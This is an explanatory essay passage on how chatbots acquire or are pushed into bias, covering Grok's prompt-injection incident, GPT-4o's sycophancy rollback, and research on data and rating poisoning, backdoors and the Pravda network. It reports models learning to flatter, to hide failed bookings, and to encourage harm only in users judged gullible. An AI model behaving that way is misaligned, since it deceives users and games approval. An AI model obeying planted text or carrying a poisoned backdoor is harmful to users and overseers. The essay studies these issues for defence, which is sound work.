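Companies still argue that the user is to blame. In July 2026 xAI sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026). If the accusation is true, the man did something far worse than the users who targeted Tay, and he deserves the blame for it. But a year earlier xAI itself had concluded that its instructions led Grok to echo hateful threads, which is hard to reconcile with calling Grok neutral.

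### Fixed weights and other people's text

Most chatbots now have fixed weights while they are in service. A user who spends a night praising Hitler to one may affect the rest of that conversation, and perhaps the notes the chatbot keeps about that user, but a stranger who opens a new conversation gets the model the developer released. The developer has weeks or months to decide which messages to keep for training a later version, whereas Microsoft had only hours with Tay.

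A chatbot with fixed weights can still repeat what people feed it. A model can wrongly treat a stranger's text in its input as an instruction, and planting text for this purpose is called prompt injection. In August 2026, users of X got Grok to post inflammatory statements that the users had written, including a false accusation that Elon Musk had committed a serious crime and a call for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

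The "glitch" in that title is Grok's explanation, but it is consistent with the report that the words came from users. The episode resembles Tay's "repeat after me" tweets, in which strangers' words appeared under the chatbot's name. It also shows that a company's preferences give little protection, since xAI almost certainly did not want Grok to post these statements about its owner.

Repeating planted text is not in itself a bias, because Grok may repeat a claim about Musk without acquiring a lasting tendency to describe him that way. But if a chatbot treats planted text as an instruction whenever it reads about a certain politician or product, its answers on that subject will be biased the way whoever planted the text wants for as long as the text stays online.

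### Filters, delays, limits and hostile tests

Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst cited by MIT Technology Review, thought Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", or given a canned reply. Tay did have some rules of this kind. According to flyingpenguin, they covered Gamergate, and Tay also gave safe, prepared answers to questions about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014.

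Lists like these block only what their writers thought of. They can miss the slogan that Tay repeated, which consists entirely of ordinary words, or a photograph of Hitler, which contains no words. A list long enough to catch most abuse would also block a pupil's question about when the Holocaust happened. Checking the finished reply as a whole works better, because it can catch a hateful statement whether the chatbot learned it, repeated it or found it in a stranger's post.

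Miller and colleagues argue that people should have monitored Tay closely for at least its first 24 hours. The public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, they say, and the attackers, unable to tell whether they were succeeding, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune. At ten seconds a tweet, reading Tay's 93,000 tweets would have taken about 258 hours, or 16 people working for all 16 hours Tay was online. That many staff would have been affordable at launch, but such monitoring would not have been affordable for long or for an audience the size of Xiaoice's.

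Reviewing what the system learns is more practical than reviewing everything it posts. The developer can collect messages, have people check each batch before the system learns from it, and keep the previous version in case the new one is worse. Miller and colleagues also praise Candid, a social network whose software learned from users' posts but used what it learned only to score other posts and hold back the hostile ones. The software could misjudge a post, but it couldn't insult anyone because it didn't write posts.

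A limit on how many messages the system learns from each account would reduce the advantage of people who write all night. In the example of the 200 organised users, it would have these effects:

| Rule | Group's share of all messages | Group's share on the Holocaust |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 17% | 99% |
| Five messages per account | 0.2% | 50% |
| Five per account, but each member opens ten accounts | 2% | 91% |

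The limit nearly removes the group's influence on ordinary conversation. But the group still supplies half of the examples on the subject it cares about, and it can regain most of its control by opening extra accounts. A developer would therefore also need to limit learning by subject, or prevent the chatbot from learning anything about some subjects from users.

Hostile testing before release would have been the easiest safeguard for Tay. Lee wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested it "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", a different aim from finding out what a malicious stranger could do with it. Within the first hour, a few testers told to make Tay say something appalling would probably have tried having it repeat their words. Miller and colleagues suggest running such experiments on volunteers, with controlled input and approval from something like a university's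 ethics board. That would protect the public, but volunteers tend to behave better than strangers on Twitter, so some would have to play the attackers.

Testing a live-learning system once isn't enough, because it starts to change as soon as people use it. Testers would have to feed a copy of it several thousand hostile messages and then check whether its answers to polite questions had changed. A good reason to prefer fixed weights is that people use the same model that passed the test. But the text that model reads still changes every day. To catch a failure like Grok's in August 2026, testers have to plant hostile text in every place the chatbot reads, and test again whenever the developer gives it a new source.

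## GPT-4o and training on users' approval

Even if a chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, the developer can train the next version on their reactions. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This bias is unusual because its direction depends on who is asking, so a chatbot that agrees with everyone can look balanced on average even though it slants almost every answer.

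### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who reported stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

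The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including adjustments to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which assess, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

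The company called this an early assessment. Neither of its two accounts describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal. Whatever that signal contributed, the rewards taught the model a bias toward sycophancy, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model mostly gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test could hardly make up for that, because it partly counted thumbs-ups, which the new model had been trained to earn.

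Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that these testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users in the trial came back more often. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI trusted the trial over the people who had spent time talking to the model.

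OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, deception, reliability or made-up facts block a launch, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

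The withdrawal didn't make ChatGPT free of flattery. The March version that OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems of its own, according to The Decoder.

### How approval becomes flattery

A thumbs-up is partly a judgement of the answer's quality and partly a sign that the user enjoyed reading it. Suppose someone asks about a plan to put all their savings into a café. A frank answer points out that the plan leaves nothing for the second month's rent, while a flattering one calls the plan bold. The developer's main signal gives the frank answer 8 and the flattering one 6. A signal based on thumbs gives them 5 and 9, because people tend to click thumbs-up when they hear good news. If w is the weight of the thumbs signal, the total reward is:

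R = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

The frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6, when w is 0.2, but the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, when w is 0.4. The order changes when w passes one third, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin. Training then widens the leading answer's advantage, as it did with the raters who split 60 to 40 over the minimum wage.

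Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider users who hold a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. For light training, their result comes to roughly this:

rise in agreeing answers ≈ training pressure × p(1 − p) × reward gap

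Here p is the share of answers that already agree, and the reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If raters like agreement enough to make the gap positive, sycophancy rises. The term p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 per cent of the time, so for the same reward gap the first model shifts about 25 times as much. Sycophancy should therefore grow fastest where the model already agreed about half the time. Under heavier training, the highest rewards matter more than the averages, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average.

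This explains how approval can increase sycophancy, but much of it may be there already. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. One of their tests counts answers that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing of a personal problem:

| Model | After pretraining | After sample answers | After preference training |
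|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came while the models were learning from sample answers. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than human preferences.

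This result doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. The three open models learned from prepared pairs of answers, whereas OpenAI's new signal came from people rating answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Users' approval can also influence the sample answers indirectly. OpenAI says that people or existing models write these samples, and a model that had already learned to flatter might write flattering samples for a new model to learn from.

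### A warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the cycle several times.

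They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

| Situation | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
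| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Not every patient would realistically reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent while giving everyone else suitable advice. In a further test, it did this even without notes describing the first group as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the other users.

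Someone who read 100 random conversations with such a model would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group. Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem in the 2 per cent experiment, where the model scored the same as before training. The GPT-4o update was easier to catch because it flattered many people openly.

The researchers tested two safeguards, with disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it supplied up to 75 per cent of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking experiment it led the model to stop lying about bookings and discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

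These experiments show that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users, but they do not measure how often commercial training produces this behaviour. No real people took part, and the researchers call the third situation unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour. A model has less to exploit when paid raters judge its answers, because it usually has no information about them. Users reveal a great deal about themselves, and some could also give false ratings on purpose.

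### Sycophancy in current models

Later studies with real people confirm that they often prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

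In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a franker one. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the sycophantic chatbot, even though it left people less willing to repair their relationships.

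Newer models still give in when users push back. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had a simulated user argue repeatedly against GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. With no special instructions, the model ended with 59.6 per cent of its answers correct. A system prompt that put accuracy above agreement raised this to 81.9 per cent, and one that demanded agreement lowered it to 8.7 per cent. Nearly 400 people then used versions of the model to discuss policy or improve an email. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the versions with added flattery significantly higher than the ordinary one.

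That last finding suggests a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, similarly found that people considered a more sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Their experiment included 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. But Conlon and Schwardmann's main result was that talking to it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers they had asked for predictions, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. It probably narrowed because people learned something from the chatbot and made allowances for its flattery.

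This is compatible with the damage Cheng and colleagues found, because they compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, not with no chatbot. A flattering adviser can be better than none but still worse than an honest one. People may also find it harder to discount flattery about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

It is unclear whether models are getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study that found the tendency to agree with users had grown worse, as had two other known weaknesses of language models. Almost half of the known weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The two studies may have measured different things, since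 supporting someone's plans is not the same as giving up a fact. The problem persists at least on facts. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes research by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established climate science.

### Memory tilts answers without retraining

Memory can produce a similar effect without changing the model's weights. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, mostly American students. They asked several models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile made from each person's conversations. The profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

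Political explanations moved towards a user's views only when the model could infer them. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least roughly for 71 per cent of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent.

In the preliminary results of the Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, memory moved ChatGPT's answers about the midterms 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The researchers asked participants about their politics but never passed this information to ChatGPT, so it had only earlier conversations to draw on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

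ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so some of the difference between two answers is chance. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of answers given without memory. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than those pairs did, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale.

Few readers would notice a shift of a tenth of a point in a single answer. Auditors could easily miss it too, because the answers Democrats and Republicans receive shift in opposite directions, so the average across users may stay near zero. But the shift could affect many people. Between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask.

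### Tests, slower ratings and control of memory

If OpenAI had tested for sycophancy and blocked any release that failed, it would probably have stopped the April update, since it could see the problem after two days of use. Such a test would be less effective against the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. They suggest inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of conversation the model was trained on, which only the developer can do. The developer should also test the model with realistic memories, because a test on accounts without memories would have missed most of what Jain and colleagues found.

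Sycophancy scores also depend on the details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing a user's claim as a question substantially changed how sycophantic a model appeared. It also notes that most tests rely on an automated judge that nobody has checked against people's perceptions. A company that chose its own test would have some room to pick one that made its model look less sycophantic.

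A model could also get a perfect score by never changing its answer, if the test only includes users who argue for wrong answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns against this kind of overcorrection. A better test would also include users who are right, and check that the model changes its answer when they correct it.

Reducing the weight of instant approval deals with the cause more directly. OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction instead should help in some cases, but evidence from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, shows where it would fail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. Conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having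 acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

A developer that waited to measure satisfaction would therefore learn about a message the user regrets sending, but not about a conspiracy theory the user still believes a year later. Much also depends on what the company counts as satisfaction. How often people return is also a long-term measure, and according to The Decoder, it was the reason the April update was approved.

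Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for agreeing answers enough that training no longer makes the model more sycophantic. The developer would need a reliable way to recognise agreement with a false belief, which is easier when the belief is about arithmetic than when it is about a marriage. The penalty would also leave in place any sycophancy the model had before this training. If Yang and colleagues are right, most of the sycophancy is already there by then, and developers would also have to remove it from their sample answers.

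Letting users turn memory off is the simplest remedy for the slant that memory adds. It helps only those who know about the slant and mind it, and users who enjoy agreement have little reason to turn memory off. Even with memory off, a user may not be anonymous. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that models can often still see a user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service.

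There is a good case for keeping personalisation. OpenAI argues that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in 2025. Sharma and colleagues think a model that remembers a user's values might be less likely to lead them to act against those values. Memory also saves people from explaining their illness or their job every time they ask for help. Some of the slant found in the Princeton audit may have been useful, if ChatGPT gave more space to the issues a voter cared about.

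A developer could keep most of these benefits by limiting what memory may affect. *PersistBench* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if it ought to be neutral and factual but is swayed by stored beliefs or traits. By that standard, ChatGPT could remember that a voter worries about rent and discuss the candidates' housing policies first. But a Democrat and a Republican with the same worry should get the same account of those policies and whether they are likely to work.

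## Planted documents and planted ratings

Someone who wants to change a model can plant documents where developers collect training text, or plant ratings in the feedback that developers train on. Both are forms of data poisoning, and both are deliberate, whereas ChatGPT's users weren't trying to change GPT-4o when they clicked thumbs-up. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a large experiment in which poisoning a model took far fewer planted documents than most earlier work had assumed.

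### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

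The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would have made larger models much harder to poison.

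The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. It is also close to harmless, since it deceives nobody and a user would notice it at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model, which would be far larger than any in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text.

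A likely reason why the number matters more than the share is that ordinary text contains nothing to compete with an invented phrase. Suppose an attacker adds n documents to a collection of D ordinary ones, and a fraction f of the ordinary ones deal with the same subject. The planted share of everything the model reads on that subject is:

n / (n + fD)

An invented phrase appears in no ordinary documents, so planted documents supply all of the text containing it, however large the collection grows. If a subject comes up in one ordinary document in a million, 250 planted documents make up 71 per cent of the documents about it in a collection of 100 million, but only 2.4 per cent in a collection of 10 billion. Changing a model's output about a famous politician should therefore take much more planted text than teaching it a secret phrase.

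### Opinions, facts and larger models

The 2026 experiments on planted pretraining text used smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful behaviour set off by a trigger survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion weights.

Planted opinions seem to behave differently. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that included a trace of material praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often each model rated a statement favouring the planted company as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

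| Model and stage | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million weights, after post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights, after post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

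Post-training removed most of the planted preference, and removed more in the larger model. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their triggered behaviour. Perhaps clean post-training rarely includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor, but does train the model on many ordinary questions. Neither team tested this explanation.

Before post-training, the amount of planted text again seems to matter more than its share of the training data. A model with 65 million weights and 0.01 per cent planted text was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preferences moved by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million weights and 0.001 per cent planted text was trained on about 280,000, and its preferences moved by 11.1 points.

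Facts that a model has already learned are harder to change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on text that contradicted such facts, for example by replacing the puck in ice hockey with a ball. The models preferred the false version in 5 to 9 per cent of cases when a tenth of the text was false, and in 27 to 33 per cent when half of it was. No outsider could supply a tenth of a company's pretraining text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model also becomes worse at predicting clean text as the proportion of corrupted text rises.

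In the experiment closest to political bias, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used planted post-training examples to give models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Here too the share of planted examples mattered, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In most of the tests every example was planted, so the results apply mainly to a developer who takes a whole dataset from an untrustworthy supplier, and much less to an outsider who slips a few documents into a large collection.

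### A few users' ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one malicious user's ratings disappear among everyone else's, as developers have often assumed. The test used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. Of the 2,000 ratings in the training set, the attacker planted 200, which rewarded the claim that an invented animal called a wag exists.

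Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the version of the attack. Planted ratings had a large effect even when honest ones far outnumbered them. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false answer 73 per cent of the time with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 honest ones, compared with 34 per cent without them.

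The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 planted ratings, it went back to what it had learned in pretraining, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, the wag appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. According to the paper, a second common training method, DPO, gave comparable results, but the DPO figures look much lower, at 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers.

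Insecure computer code was the exception. After 200 planted ratings, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model can already do than to teach it that a new animal exists. They didn't test politics, but if they're right, a political slant may be easier to plant than a false fact, because a chatbot can already argue either side of most disputes.

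Nobody has shown this attack working on a commercial chatbot. The GPT-4o case shows that user ratings can change how a chatbot behaves, but companies may screen ratings in ways that outsiders can't examine.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant text for chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that appeared two months after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The network has at least 150 domains in 46 languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that it publishes more than 10,000 articles a day, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). According to Meduza (2025), the Project concluded that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than to reach human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". This conclusion is an inference about motive, but the volume of articles makes it reasonable.

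In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's falsehoods. It reported that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33 per cent of answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in a Harvard journal, found far less repetition. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of these citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories on subjects mainstream outlets hadn't covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects with so little reliable information that a chatbot searching the web finds little except propaganda.

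They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all of its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains part of the gap. The company tests chatbots as three kinds of user, two of them being people who ask leading questions and people who want to produce propaganda. That is a fair test of a chatbot's safeguards, but a poor estimate of what an ordinary reader sees. The reply is also limited, because it used only 13 questions, in English, on a single day.

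A network that invents an event also creates a data void around it, because reliable outlets don't report on things that haven't happened. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Mistral Large, a French model, confirmed the capture in one answer and found no evidence for it in another. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

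### Training or search

The Volnoye answers almost certainly came from web search. Russia's claim dated from July 2026 and Mistral's answer described the situation in August, so the claim had hardly any time to enter a model's training text. The Pravda links in the 2025 reply also point to search. A developer can remove a site from search within hours, but a claim in a model's weights stays until further training changes it.

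None of these audits shows that the network has changed a model's weights, though it could have, since Chinese state media reached training sets apparently without anyone intending it. The 250-document result makes 3.6 million articles a year sound more alarming than they are, because most of the war in Ukraine gets heavy coverage and f in the formula above is therefore large. But f is close to 0 for an invented battle in a small village, so planted text on such a subject could dominate both the search results and the training data. To find out whether planted text has changed the weights, an auditor would have to ask the same questions with search switched off.

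Audits in 2026 produced very different rates because they asked about different things. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation created by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six answers supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

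| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda falsehoods | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, some very obscure | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Narratives the Kremlin promotes | Under 10% |

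GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a test by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that counted citations instead. State-aligned material appeared in 57 per cent of answers, but an answer can cite a state outlet to contradict it.

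The risk looks low for someone who asks an ordinary question about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro found that models aligned with Kremlin narratives even less often on such questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, found that chatbots mostly countered state falsehoods. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still countered them most of the time.

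The problem is mainly with obscure questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro write that Claude almost always corrects Kremlin perspectives, yet in GDI's test it flagged or contradicted only 60 per cent of the claims it repeated. In a data void, Claude has little information with which to correct such claims.

Besides Russia, China is reportedly involved. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

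### Filtering and tracing the training text

Developers' ordinary filters already throw out most planted text, without looking for it. Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments that strangers leave on web pages, using archived pages so that they didn't have to plant anything on real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages, 71.9 per cent of those comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the quality filters:

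0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So roughly one attempt in 750 would put a planted comment into the training set. But those filters don't separate planted comments from genuine ones, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent, and an attacker with automated accounts can make a great many attempts. The estimate is also based on one openly published set of filters, and a company's own filters may work better or worse.

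Having another model rewrite the text before training helps against some attacks. In the same study, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A good paraphrase should preserve a text's claims, including planted ones.

Checking the data more carefully may not help either. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that examine or alter the training examples, and none reliably removed the planted sentiment. One defence used a language model that had been given a full description of the attack, and another paraphrased every example.

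A developer who can't recognise planted text by reading it has to check where it came from. A provenance record lists each document's source and when it was collected, so the developer can distrust a supplier or remove everything from a source found to be hostile. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new comments. They didn't measure how well either method would work. Both would discard a lot of ordinary people's writing and could add bias, as the filter on C4 did when it removed African-American English.

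Even an imperfect filter can help when an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents. If a filter had caught two-thirds of the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, about 83 would have remained, and even 100 weren't enough for the attack to work. The attacker could plant more, but would then be easier to notice.

### Excluding and labelling sources

For web search, GDI tested a defence that gives the model a list of sites it may not use. It barred Claude from 191 sites and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The list cut the number of answers that drew on search results including those sites from 30 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 without the list and 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the list was much better at removing the sites than at removing their claims,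 which had presumably spread to other pages.

A list also needs constant updating, because the network has 150 domains and can register more. Companies don't consistently exclude even the best-known outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders investigation which found that most chatbots give users access to material from Russian state media under EU sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. Greene and Shapiro's finding that Gemini does not cite Kremlin domains suggests that a company can exclude such outlets if it chooses to.

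Claude's answer about Volnoye seems a better model than a blanket ban. Claude told the reader who had made the claim and that no independent source had confirmed it. An answer can include this even when the site is new and not on any list. The data-void study similarly recommends warning users when reliable sources for a search are scarce, and suggests that search companies work with news organisations to fill the gaps. Filling gaps this way would work for a neglected subject, but it would be slow against a network that can invent a battle in an afternoon.

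### Checking ratings and testing the trained model

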